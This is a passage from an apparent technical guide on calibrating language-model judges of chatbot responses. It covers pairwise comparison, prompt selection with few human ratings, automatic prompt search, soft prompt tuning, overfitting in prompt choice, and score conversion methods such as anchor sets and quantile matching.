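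The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing 1,000 responses with one another in both orders takes 999,000 calls, and every prompt must hold two responses and often two conversations. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) still applies pairwise preferences to thousands of texts.

Comparing equally good responses is harder. If two responses are both free of grammatical errors, a judge that must choose will still pick one, perhaps the longer or livelier one, so the resulting ranking doesn't measure grammar. If the developer allows ties, every pair may be a tie. RewardBench doesn't test how judges handle equally good responses, because one response in each of its pairs is better.

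### PairEval

*PairEval* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) adapts comparison to dialogue. Its judge compares each chatbot response, in its own conversation, with three human replies from other conversations, rather than comparing every response with every other. The model answers "A" or "B", and the score is the average probability that the chatbot's response is better, over the three comparisons and both orders. This takes six calls per response.

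The team trained Llama 2 7B for the task on pairs of real and unsuitable replies. As a control, they trained the same model on the same data to answer whether a single reply was good, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Over six dialogue datasets, PairEval's average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.585, against 0.498 for the control. PairEval's average Spearman correlation was only slightly higher than the control's, at 0.631 against 0.618, and that lead came entirely from one dataset. On the other five, the control averaged 0.651 and PairEval 0.645.

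Comparison therefore improved the spacing of the scores more than their order. In two examples from Park and colleagues, people rated the responses 3.0 and 3.9, and the control's probabilities of "yes" were 0.99 and 0.98, so its printed answer would have been "yes" for both. PairEval's scores of 0.47 and 0.33 were further apart, but they can't be compared directly with the human ratings because the examples come from different datasets. Within its own dataset, each method ranked the second response higher than the first, as people did.

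PairEval preferred the original response to a damaged one 96.2% of the time, against 88.2% for the control. The largest gain was on repetition (98.4% against 71.9%). However, PairEval's prompt contained both responses, while the control rated them separately.

Much of PairEval's success depends on training. With a single comparison reply, its average Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat was 0.72 after training and 0.43 without it. The untrained model was also sensitive to the order of the responses. On the FED dataset, its Pearson correlation was 0.41 when the response under test came first and 0.23 when it came second. A developer who prompts a small model to compare responses without training it should expect results closer to the untrained model's.

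### When the probabilities are constant too

Weighted means can't help if the probabilities are also the same for every response. If a judge always assigns a probability of 0.99 to a score of 5 and 0.01 to a score of 4, every weighted mean is 4.99. Averages of repeated samples would differ slightly, but only by chance. A comparison or a probe might still find a difference, because neither relies on those probabilities.

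The developer can check this with her 20 clean responses and their damaged copies. Suppose the judge prints a 5 for all 40, but the weighted mean falls from about 4.99 for the clean response to 4.93 for the damaged copy in 18 of the 20 pairs. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so the judge does respond to the errors, even though the printed scores don't show it. If the mean rises about as often as it falls, she needs a different prompt or judge.

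## Choosing and improving a prompt with a few human ratings

A developer whose judge gives nearly every response a 5 can try other prompts, but she needs human ratings to tell which is better. Prompt calibration means choosing or rewriting the prompt so that the judge's scores agree better with a small set of human ratings, without changing the judge. It often works, but with few ratings it is easy to pick a prompt that agrees with them only by chance.

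### The procedure

Suppose the developer can pay for about 500 ratings of grammaticality. She could proceed like this:

1. Three people rate 20 responses using a draft definition, give a reason for each rating, and settle what counts as an error.
2. She collects 150 new responses of varied quality, about half at random from her chatbots' logs and half because she suspects a flaw.
3. The three people rate all 150 without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's, and she correlates each pair of raters to measure their agreement.
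4. She splits the responses at random into 20 that may serve as examples in a prompt, 65 for comparing prompts (the development set) and 65 for the final check (the test set). Responses from one conversation stay together, so that the test set holds nothing she has already worked on.
5. She writes about ten candidate prompts that differ in their definition, scale or examples.
6. She runs them on the development set and discards any that give almost every response the same score although people did not.
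7. She compares the rest by their correlation with the average human rating and by the share of flawed responses they catch.
8. She reads the responses on which the best candidates and the raters disagree most, revises the definition in the prompt, and compares again.
9. She runs the winner once on the test set and reports that result.

If reading the disagreements changes her mind about what grammaticality should cover, people have to rate the responses again, because the existing ratings follow the wrong standard. The 20 practice responses are meant to make this less likely. If she revises the prompt because the final check went badly, the test set has become part of the development set, and she needs new items for the next check.

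A practitioners' guide, skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, recommends a similar split for about 100 pass-or-fail items, about half of them fails. The user revises the prompt until the judge correctly labels more than 90% of the passes and more than 90% of the fails in the development items, then runs it once on the test items. With so few items, the final figure is imprecise. If the judge correctly labels 20 of the 22 fails in a test set, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on fails is 71% to 99%.

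### Candidates with an undefined correlation

If a candidate prompt gives all 65 development responses the same score, its correlation with the human ratings is undefined. The developer should first check whether the human ratings vary. If they don't, every candidate's correlation will be undefined, and she needs a more varied sample. If they do, the candidate can't rank these responses, and she should treat it as no better than random scores. Before dropping it, she can check the raw output for default values and the score probabilities for differences that don't show in the printed scores.

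A program that searches for prompts needs an explicit rule for constant scores, whose correlation with human ratings is undefined (NaN). Python's `max` function returns NaN if it comes first in the list and ignores it otherwise, while NumPy's `argmax` always selects NaN. Without a rule, the search could therefore choose a prompt that gives the same score every time. Counting an undefined correlation as 0 during the search avoids this.

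Leaving undefined correlations out of an average is no better. A candidate prompt with correlations of 0.5 for relevance, 0.4 for coherence and no value for grammaticality would average 0.45, and would beat a candidate with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which averages 0.4.

Some searches minimise the average absolute difference from the human ratings, which is always defined but can favour constant scores. In the earlier comparison of three faulty judges, the constant judge was off by only 0.2 points on average, while the harsh judge was off by 1.0 despite ranking every response correctly. When Chu and colleagues searched for prompts this way, they added a bonus for varied scores, measured by entropy. This discourages constant scores, but the bonus increases for random scores too.

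### Criteria drafted from rated examples

People can often rate responses more easily than they can explain their standard. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer the standard from human ratings. Their method, AutoCalibrate, first shows GPT-4 a few rated texts and asks for scoring criteria that would explain the ratings. For news summaries, they used samples of 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 texts. They drew four random samples of each size and generated three drafts of the criteria from each sample, for a total of 60 drafts for each quality being rated.

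GPT-4 then rates the human-rated texts using each draft of the criteria, and the method keeps the drafts whose ratings correlate best with the human ratings. For each of these drafts, GPT-4 gets one, two or four texts on which its ratings and the human ratings differed strongly, and revises the criteria. It may correct them, reword them or add a rule. The method returns the draft or revision whose ratings correlate best with the human ratings.

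The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings. The judge is GPT-4 in both columns.

| Material | No criteria in the prompt | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Sentences written from structured data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.643 | 0.703 |

On NewsRoom, the drafts alone reached 0.614, so revision accounted for less than half of the gain. On SummEval, the correlation for fluency, the quality closest to grammaticality, rose from 0.440 to 0.487. None of the material is dialogue. The comparison prompt also had no criteria, so the results don't show that GPT-4's criteria are better than a paragraph written by a careful person.

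The method can find criteria that few people would think of. The draft criteria for fluency on NewsRoom covered errors, vocabulary and repetition. Given some disagreements, GPT-4 added that a summary should use the correct format and not be a list of bullet points, and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.64. The criteria are in plain words, so a developer can read them and decide whether to keep such a rule.

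Criteria that described a good text in general terms did about as well as criteria that described each score separately, and 8 to 12 examples were enough to draft criteria. But AutoCalibrate selects criteria by their correlation with the same ratings that supplied the examples, so the selected criteria need testing on other items.

### Automatic search on dialogue ratings

AutoCalibrate changes only the criteria. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to vary eight parts of the prompt together, including the scale, the number of rated examples, the criteria, the order of the parts, and whether the judge explains its score. The options combine into 12,960 prompts, but the program could test only 71 for each quality.

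It starts from a widely used prompt and changes one part at a time. This takes 21 tests, including one of the starting prompt, and gives a rough estimate of how much each option helps. The other 50 tests go to new combinations. When the program considers replacing option c with option j, it calculates

$$B = A_j - A_c + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{M_j}}$$

where the A terms are the estimated benefits of the two options, t is the number of the search step, M_j is how often option j has come up so far, and λ sets the weight of the last term. Replacements with a higher B are more likely. The last term favours options that the program has rarely tried, in case their first estimate was too low. Sometimes the program instead tries the untested combination with the highest total estimate.

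Wen and colleagues ran the search on half of the Topical-Chat dialogue responses and measured Spearman correlations on the other half:

| Quality | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.661 | 0.394 | 0.598 |
| Engagingness | 0.635 | 0.743 | 0.635 | 0.760 |
| Groundedness | 0.530 | 0.866 | 0.517 | 0.795 |
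| Naturalness | 0.536 | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.635 |
| Average | 0.562 | 0.740 | 0.511 | 0.697 |

These gains are large, were measured on responses not used in the search, and are the best evidence that calibration can help a dialogue judge. Almost half of GPT-4o-mini's improvement comes from groundedness. The choice of search method matters less than searching at all, since a simple search that keeps the best of several random changes reached 0.668 with GPT-4o-mini.

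The search costs about 8 dollars per quality with GPT-4o-mini. With ratings for about 100 items per dataset, a fifth of the usual number, Qwen's results were only slightly worse and still better than with hand-written prompts.

Wen and colleagues found few prompt options that helped everywhere. Adding ten rated examples helped GPT-4o-mini on average but hurt Qwen, and the effect varied widely between datasets for both. Whole prompts carried over better, and one found by searching on the engagingness of stories gave Qwen a correlation of 0.737 on dialogue, compared with 0.760 for a prompt found by searching on dialogue itself. A developer with very few ratings could therefore start from a prompt that someone else has calibrated for the same quality.

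### When the conversations change

A calibrated prompt can become worse than the original if the responses change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this with streams of 500 rated turns from shopping chatbots. A program revised the judge's prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns. In one method, GPT-5.4 wrote 12 new scoring guides, six from scratch and six based on the current one. The program compared them with the current prompt on a batch of rated turns and kept the best.

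Some streams began with low-rated turns and switched to higher-rated ones after turn 214. Compared with the original prompt, a medium-sized version of this method gave GPT-5.4-nano an average error that was 58% lower just before the switch, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end of the stream. The revised prompts may have biased the judge toward low scores, though Kleinkop and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. Such a mismatch can also arise unplanned, as it did when the Charles University team's 156 practice turns turned out not to resemble the test set.

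Revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 points gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for revising it on a fixed schedule. But the experiment assumed that a correct human rating arrives immediately after every turn. A developer who has people rate 20 new responses every month would notice a change much later.

### Retrieving examples with their reasons

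Another approach shows the judge how people rated similar responses, without changing the prompt's wording. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used it in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* to score 90,000 chatbot replies after collecting human ratings for only 36. Some chatbots had instructions to be sarcastic, some to be cold, and the rest had no special instructions. The conversations covered entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. The 36 rated replies include one for each combination of style, subject and part of the conversation (early, middle or late).

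Five people rated each of the 36 replies on seven-point scales and wrote a short reason for every rating. When the judge scores a new reply, its prompt includes three of the 36, matched by style, subject and part of the conversation. Each comes with all five ratings and reasons instead of an average, so the prompt shows where people disagreed and why.

Reani and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with the average human rating on held-out replies. Krippendorff's alpha, in the second column, measures agreement among the human raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

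| Quality | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge's Spearman correlation | Judge's average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.79 | 0.897 | 0.8 |
| Negative emotion | 0.92 | 0.944 | 0.7 |
| Inappropriate behaviour | 0.94 | 0.902 | 0.6 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.892 | 0.4 |
| Human-likeness | 0.59 | 0.480 | 2.0 |

Most of these correlations are very high, but the study design makes high correlations easier to achieve. Sarcastic replies are much harsher than the others, and the program picks examples partly by style. A judge that ignored the new reply and copied the average rating of its three examples would still give sarcastic replies high scores for negative emotion and other replies low scores. Correlations within each style would show whether the judge does more than copy the example ratings.

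A developer who retrieves examples can run the same check by using the retrieved examples' average rating as a score. If the judge does no better than that average, it adds nothing to the retrieved ratings. She should also compare her prompt with one that always uses the same examples. Fixed examples did slightly better than retrieved ones when Plátek and colleagues tried both with ChatGPT.

### Learning vectors instead of words

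A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Soft prompt tuning adds extra vectors that correspond to no word and adjusts them until the judge's scores match human ratings. If e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the ordinary prompt and p₁ to pₘ are the extra ones, the model processes

$$(p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

Training changes only the p vectors, to make the model more likely to produce the human score y. It minimises −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model assigns to y. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with judges that a company offers only through an online interface.

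In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained 32 such vectors for each combination of four open models and three qualities (bias, toxicity and personalisation). Each vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a set of 32 has 131,072 trainable numbers, while the model's own parameters, about 8 billion, stay fixed. The training set had 9,615 chatbot turns and the test set 1,941, each with ratings from three people.

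Some judges gave nearly constant scores before training. Given a short definition, the two Qwen models mostly gave 1s and 2s for toxicity, where 5 means harmless, while people mostly gave 4s and 5s. Training raised the smaller Qwen model's alpha from −0.754 to 0.735 for toxicity and from −0.762 to 0.746 for bias. Agreement improved for every model on every quality. The larger Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, beat both GPT models in the comparison on all three qualities.

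Changing the prompt, without any training, sometimes greatly improved agreement with the human ratings. When the larger Qwen model got the guideline written for the human annotators instead of the short definition, its alpha for toxicity rose from −0.398 to 0.757. The guideline also raised the alpha of Llama 3.1 8B, which had partly reversed the scale, from −0.539 to 0.644. For bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and not others. If a judge gives nearly constant scores, the raters' full instructions are worth trying before anything more elaborate.

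Even random vectors sometimes improved the worst judges. Almost any change may spread out a near-constant judge's scores, so an improvement over such a judge is weak evidence that a new prompt conveys the human standard. The trained vectors did better than the random ones in nearly all cases. They also improved toxicity ratings on 940 texts from a different dataset, where the larger Qwen model reached an alpha of 0.619.

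The study used three human ratings for each training turn, or nearly 29,000 for each quality. Soft prompt tuning may work with fewer, but these results don't show that it would work with 150.

### The risk of choosing by luck

With n items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√(n−3), which is 0.15 for 50 items. If 20 prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the top scorer's correlation will be too high by 1.87 standard errors on average, or about 0.27. With 156 items, the standard error is 0.08 and the overestimate is about 0.15.

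Errors are smaller when the true correlation is high. If all 20 prompts have a true correlation of 0.35, the best-scoring prompt on 50 items will have a measured correlation of about 0.58. Errors are also rarely independent, because all the prompts are tested with the same judge on the same responses and human ratings. If the errors of any two prompts correlate at c, the overestimate shrinks by a factor of √(1−c), so c = 0.75 halves it.

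The table uses the formula for correlations near zero. The last column assumes c = 0.75 and gives the difference between two prompts that chance would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Items | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, c = 0.75 | Convincing difference between two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 156 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

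Held-out items expose the exaggeration because the winning prompt's luck does not carry over to them. In the example with true correlations of 0.35, its correlation will fall from 0.58 to about 0.35 on fresh items. Chu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they searched for better instructions for rating the coherence of news summaries. They used OPRO, in which a language model proposes new prompts based on the scores of earlier ones. Over 50 rounds of two proposals each, the score on the calibration summaries rose from 51.9 to 62.2, but the Pearson correlation with expert ratings on held-out summaries fell from 0.599 to 0.466.

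OPRO learned from only about 80 summaries of five articles. GRIPS used twice as many summaries and only deleted, swapped or otherwise edited words in the original instruction. Its best prompt was barely grammatical, but it raised the correlation on held-out summaries to 0.614. OPRO's prompt was longer and looked more sensible, and it would have seemed a clear improvement without the held-out summaries.

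The held-out set must not be tiny. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 human-rated answers to improve a judge and 10 to check it. Average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Since each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, that gain is equivalent to a half-point change on about one of the ten answers for each quality rated.

When prompts are chosen by their test-set scores, luck can again inflate the reported result. For their main comparison, Janusko and colleagues trained each soft prompt from two starting points and reported whichever did better on the test set. If two options are equally good, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value. This inflation is negligible for the larger Qwen model, whose results varied by at most 0.015 between training runs. For the smallest Llama model's personalisation ratings, which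 varied by 0.09, it could be about 0.05.

### Cross-validation

With only about 100 ratings, the developer may not want to set half of them aside for testing. She can instead use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the responses into five groups. She chooses the best prompt on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used once for testing. The average of the five results estimates how well her way of choosing works. She then makes the final choice using all the responses.

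Different prompts may perform best in different rounds, and one may produce lower scores than another, so she should calculate the correlation within each group and average the five values instead of pooling all the scores.

Cross-validation only works if, in each round, the researcher repeats every step that uses the ratings. A program can redo a whole search each time, but a researcher who has read the disagreements in all five groups can't forget them, so she still needs to test a prompt she revised by hand on fresh items.

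### How many ratings are enough

The number of rated items a developer needs depends on how small an improvement she hopes to detect. By the formula behind the table, she needs about 200 items to detect a difference of 0.1 between two prompts, and about 800 to detect a difference of 0.05. Most changes to a prompt's scale or layout have effects closer to 0.05. With 50 items, she can reject prompts that fail badly but can't choose among good ones, so she may as well use the simplest.

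She can also use her own data to estimate how many ratings she needs. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested a way of correcting scores by fitting it to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 rated items, with ten random selections of each size. She can do the same with prompts, choosing the best one on each selection. If ten random sets of 40 responses lead her to seven different prompts, 40 is too few. If they nearly always lead to the same one, more ratings are unlikely to change her choice.

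A mediocre prompt may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better. Stureborg (2024) found in *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics* that even a measure with a low correlation with human ratings can be used to rank systems with confidence over a few hundred examples. In that case, scoring more responses costs less than collecting more human ratings, as long as the judge treats both chatbots alike.

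### Too few bad responses

For grammaticality, the number of flawed responses in the development set matters more than the total number of responses. If 2% of a chatbot's responses have a grammar error, a random development set of 65 contains about one on average and has a 27% chance of containing none. No method can learn what deserves a 3 from a set without errors. Examples in the prompt would all have a 5, and a model asked to infer the criteria would be given only error-free responses.

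Suppose one prompt makes the judge catch half of all grammar errors and another makes it catch 80%. If the prompts are compared on two flawed responses, the better one catches more of them only 56% of the time. With 20 flawed responses, it does so 97% of the time. If 2% of responses have grammar errors, someone choosing between the prompts would have to read about 1,000 randomly selected responses to find 20 flawed ones, and would need another 20 for the test set.

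A sample with too few flaws can look reassuring. In *ClickSight*, Radmehr, Tran and colleagues (2026) calibrated a judge on 30 descriptions of students' behaviour, all written by GPT-5, and measured its agreement with two experts on the same 30. One of the four criteria, comprehensibility, includes correct grammar. The two experts agreed perfectly on this criterion, and the judge later passed every GPT-5 description. Perhaps all the descriptions were clear, since GPT-5 rarely makes grammar errors. But agreement on 30 well-written texts can't show that the judge would have noticed a badly written one.

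The developer can find flawed responses faster by searching for user complaints, adding responses from an older or smaller chatbot, or deliberately damaging good responses. But raising the share of flawed responses in the sample changes the judge's correlation with human ratings. A judge that catches 80% of flawed responses and wrongly marks down 5% of good ones has a correlation of 0.76 if half the responses are flawed, but 0.43 if 2% are. At 2%, three out of four responses it marks down are good. The catch rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on the share of flawed responses in this way, so she should report both.

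### When the raters disagree

Raters may disagree because one is harsher than the others. If they still rank the responses in the same order, subtracting each rater's average before combining the ratings can correct for this. If they rank the responses differently, their reasons may show that they are using different definitions, such as whether a missing full stop counts as a grammar error. A clearer definition can settle that, but people then have to rate the responses again.

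When choosing a prompt, it is usually better to spend money on rating more responses than on adding raters for each response. Adding raters does make the scores more reliable. When two raters correlate at 0.4, the average of three has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of five 0.77. But suppose a researcher can afford 300 ratings, and two prompts would correlate at 0.5 and 0.4 with the average rating of a very large panel. With three raters for each of 100 responses, the expected difference between the prompts' correlations is 0.08, and each correlation has a standard error of about 0.10. With one rater for each of 300 responses, the expected difference shrinks to 0.06, but the standard error also falls to about 0.06.

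She still needs several raters to score some of the same responses, or she won't know how much they disagree. Thirty or forty shared responses give a rough idea, and the raters can divide the rest. If flawed responses are hard to find, though, it is worth having several raters score each one.

Some disagreement remains even with a clear definition, because people judge the same quality differently. Human-likeness was such a case for Reani and colleagues. Their judge was off by an average of two points on a seven-point scale, even though it had been given the raters' reasons. If the raters can't agree, a higher correlation with their average may only mean that the prompt has been fitted to those particular people. The researcher can check this by calibrating the prompt on two raters and testing it on the third, or she can replace the question with a narrower one, such as whether the response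 contains a subject-verb agreement error.

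## Correcting the scores after the judge has given them

Human ratings can help a developer choose a better prompt, but she can also leave the judge and its prompt alone and convert its scores. This is score calibration, which means fitting a function that turns each of the judge's scores into a score on the human scale. A simple version gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as human ratings of the same items:

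$$t(c) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\,(c - \mu_m)$$

Here c is the judge's score, μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, and μₕ and σₕ are those of the human ratings. Suppose the judge's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the human ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3.5 is one standard deviation above the judge's average, so it becomes a 5. If a judge gives every response the same score, σₘ is zero and the formula is undefined.

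### Judging conversations between strangers

In September 2026, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues tested this kind of conversion in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations in which pairs of strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a long survey. The researchers combined the answers into a success score from 0 to 1, which they could calculate for 1,636 conversations. They classed 91 as highly successful, 35 as unsuccessful and the other 1,510 as in between.

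Four judges rated each conversation from 0 to 10. Three accepted either the recording or the transcript, and the fourth accepted only the transcript. The highest Spearman correlation with the success scores was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal, which summarised the recording before giving a score. Qwen3.5-27B came second with 0.28.

The researchers also had the judges compare pairs of conversations directly. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the more successful conversation. Each extreme pair matches a highly successful conversation with an unsuccessful one. In the 1,000 general pairs, the two conversations' success scores differ by more than 0.1.

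| Judge | General pairs, from separate scores | General pairs, compared directly | Extreme pairs, from separate scores | Extreme pairs, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, recording | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, transcript | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, transcript | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5, transcript | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
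| Always the longer transcript | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

Comparing two conversations directly helped the last two judges, but it never beat the best results from scoring each conversation separately. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Two long conversations together also exceed the input limit of many models. On general pairs, even the best judge was only five points better than always picking the longer transcript.

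A drawback of separate scores is that every judge uses the scale differently. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, consistently scored too low. Its Spearman correlation from transcripts was 0.24, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts differences of scale as disagreement, was only 0.07. If one paper reports an average of 6 from one judge and another reports 8 from a different judge, readers can't tell which conversations went better.

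### A fixed set of 32 conversations

Züfle and colleagues therefore propose an anchor set, a small fixed set of human-rated items that every new judge scores so that its other scores can be converted. Their set has 32 CANDOR conversations, whose success scores average 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a new judge's scores for these conversations average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a 7.5 for another conversation is one standard deviation above the judge's average and converts to 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88. This requires no new human ratings, but the judge has to process nearly 18 hours of conversation.

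To compare conversion functions, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the converted scores and the human ones. For two sets of n scores, this means sorting both, pairing the lowest with the lowest and so on, and averaging the gaps:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right|$$

If people score four conversations 3, 4, 5 and 5, and a judge gives all four a 5, the gaps are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the distance, which is their average, is 0.75.

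The table gives average distances for conversations outside the anchor set. The researchers either picked 32 anchors at random or searched 1,000 random sets for one that worked well for the other judges.

| Conversion | Random anchors | Selected anchors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Straight line fitted by least squares | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching the lowest and highest scores | 1.11 | 0.81 |
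| Matching mean and standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Straight line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.48 | 0.41 |

With random anchors, the least-squares line was slightly worse than no conversion. Matching the lowest and highest scores did worst, probably because it depends entirely on the most unusual conversations. Careful selection helped most with small anchor sets. Matching mean and standard deviation left a distance of 0.64 with eight random anchors and 0.49 with eight selected ones, but with 128 anchors selection made almost no difference. Random sets of 32 can easily be unrepresentative, and about half would contain none of the 35 unsuccessful conversations.

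The researchers recommend matching mean and standard deviation, which did almost as well as the best method and needs only simple arithmetic.

These distances are apparently in points on the 0-to-10 scale, since one of them exceeds 1. The human scores for the anchors have a standard deviation of 0.94 on that scale. If the human scores for all the conversations vary about as much and follow a bell curve, a judge that gave every conversation the average human score would be about 0.75 points from the human distribution. The judges' unconverted scores were hardly closer.

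The Wasserstein distance also ignores which conversation got which score. If people rate five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the distance is zero even though the correlation is −1.

### From strangers to flight bookings

Züfle and colleagues then tested whether a conversion fitted to CANDOR works on a different kind of conversation. They recorded 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked a flight for two or rescheduled one passenger. The conversations covered 40 tasks, such as booking a particular route on a particular date. Each task was recorded five times, once with a human agent and once with each of four commercial voice systems (from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Inworld). Raters compared recordings of the same task in pairs, judging which agent handled it better and which sounded more human.

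Individual raters agreed with the majority of the others on 84.2% of pairs for the task and 86.7% for humanness. The best judge for the task reached 64.7%, and a different judge was best for humanness, at 67.2%. Always preferring the shorter conversation would have scored 65.0% for the task and 60.4% for humanness. Only three of the judges' 18 results were significantly better than chance.

Qwen3-Omni, working from recordings, was right only 38% of the time on both questions, possibly because of conversation length. The more successful conversations between strangers tended to be longer, while the better bookings tended to be shorter, so a judge that favours long conversations would do well on the first dataset and badly on the second.

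The conversion did bring the judges' scales together. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between two judges' scores for the booking conversations.

| Quality | Before conversion | Mean and standard deviation matched | Line with smallest Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Handling of the task | 2.31 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Humanness | 3.08 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

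This result is useful to anyone comparing scores from different judges. But the raters compared conversations without scoring them, so the test can't show that the shared scale matches people's. A function that converted every score to 0.785 would pass perfectly, because the distance between any two judges would be zero.

### More spread without more information

Any correction that depends only on the score leaves tied responses tied. If the correction is a strictly increasing function, it also keeps the other responses in the same order, so the Spearman correlation with human ratings doesn't change. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) confirmed this in *Quantiles, Not Points* with 17 conversion methods, four judges and five datasets, one of which consisted of multi-turn dialogues. The median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after conversion.

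Matching the standard deviation can give the scores as much spread as the developer wants, but it magnifies noise as well as real differences. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the formula multiplies every difference by ten. A weighted mean that shifts by 0.1 between two runs shifts by a full point after rescaling.

Converting printed scores can give even stranger results. Suppose a judge gives 99 responses a 5 and one a 4, while people's ratings average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. After conversion, the 99 responses each score about 4.1 and the other scores about −6, on a scale that starts at 1. The converted scores match the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, but 99 of them are still tied.

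Least-squares fitting has the opposite effect. It chooses the straight line with the smallest average squared error, which is

$$t(c) = \mu_h + r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\,(c - \mu_m)$$

where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. The only difference from the earlier formula is the factor r, which also shrinks the spread of the converted scores to r times that of the human ratings. As r approaches zero, every response gets the human average, so a judge whose scores varied now has a constant score.

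The table shows the trade-off when the correlation is 0.32 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the converted scores typically are from the human ratings.

| Conversion | Standard deviation of converted scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching mean and standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Least squares | 0.32 | 0.95 |
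| The human average for every response | 0 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores is below 0.5, rescaling the judge's scores to match the human standard deviation makes individual scores less accurate than giving every response the human average. A developer who compares conversions only by their average error would therefore favour nearly constant scores. Comparing only the distributions would favour a wider spread, which may be mostly noise.

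Subasic and colleagues recommend quantile matching, which can bend the scale as well as stretch it:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are at or below j. The function converts j to the lowest score at which people's ratings reach at least that share. For example:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
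| Judge's scores | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge's scores after conversion | 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

The judge's 3s are its lowest 10% of scores, so they become 2s, like the lowest 10% of human ratings. But 60% of the responses still get a 5, because the function cannot separate out the ones people would have given a 4. If the judge gives every response the same score, even a 3, the function changes them all to the highest human rating in the anchor set.

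On the judges in the study, which did vary their scores, quantile matching worked well. These are medians over datasets and judges on five-point scales, with the first row calculated from the reported improvements:

| Conversion | Average error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
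| Least-squares curve that never decreases | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

The two least-squares methods reduced the average error almost as much as quantile matching but brought the score distribution no closer to the human one, as expected from the argument about shrinkage. The method called "few-shot exemplar" in the study had the lowest average error, 0.52. It averages the human ratings of the anchor items whose judge scores are closest to the new score and, despite its name, puts no examples in the prompt.

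### Starting from the probabilities

A conversion can separate tied responses if it uses more than the printed score. *Bridge*, the method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, starts from the judge's probabilities for all the possible scores. It summarises them in one number z for each response, then predicts the human rating with an ordinal logistic regression:

$$P(\text{human rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_k - bz)}}$$

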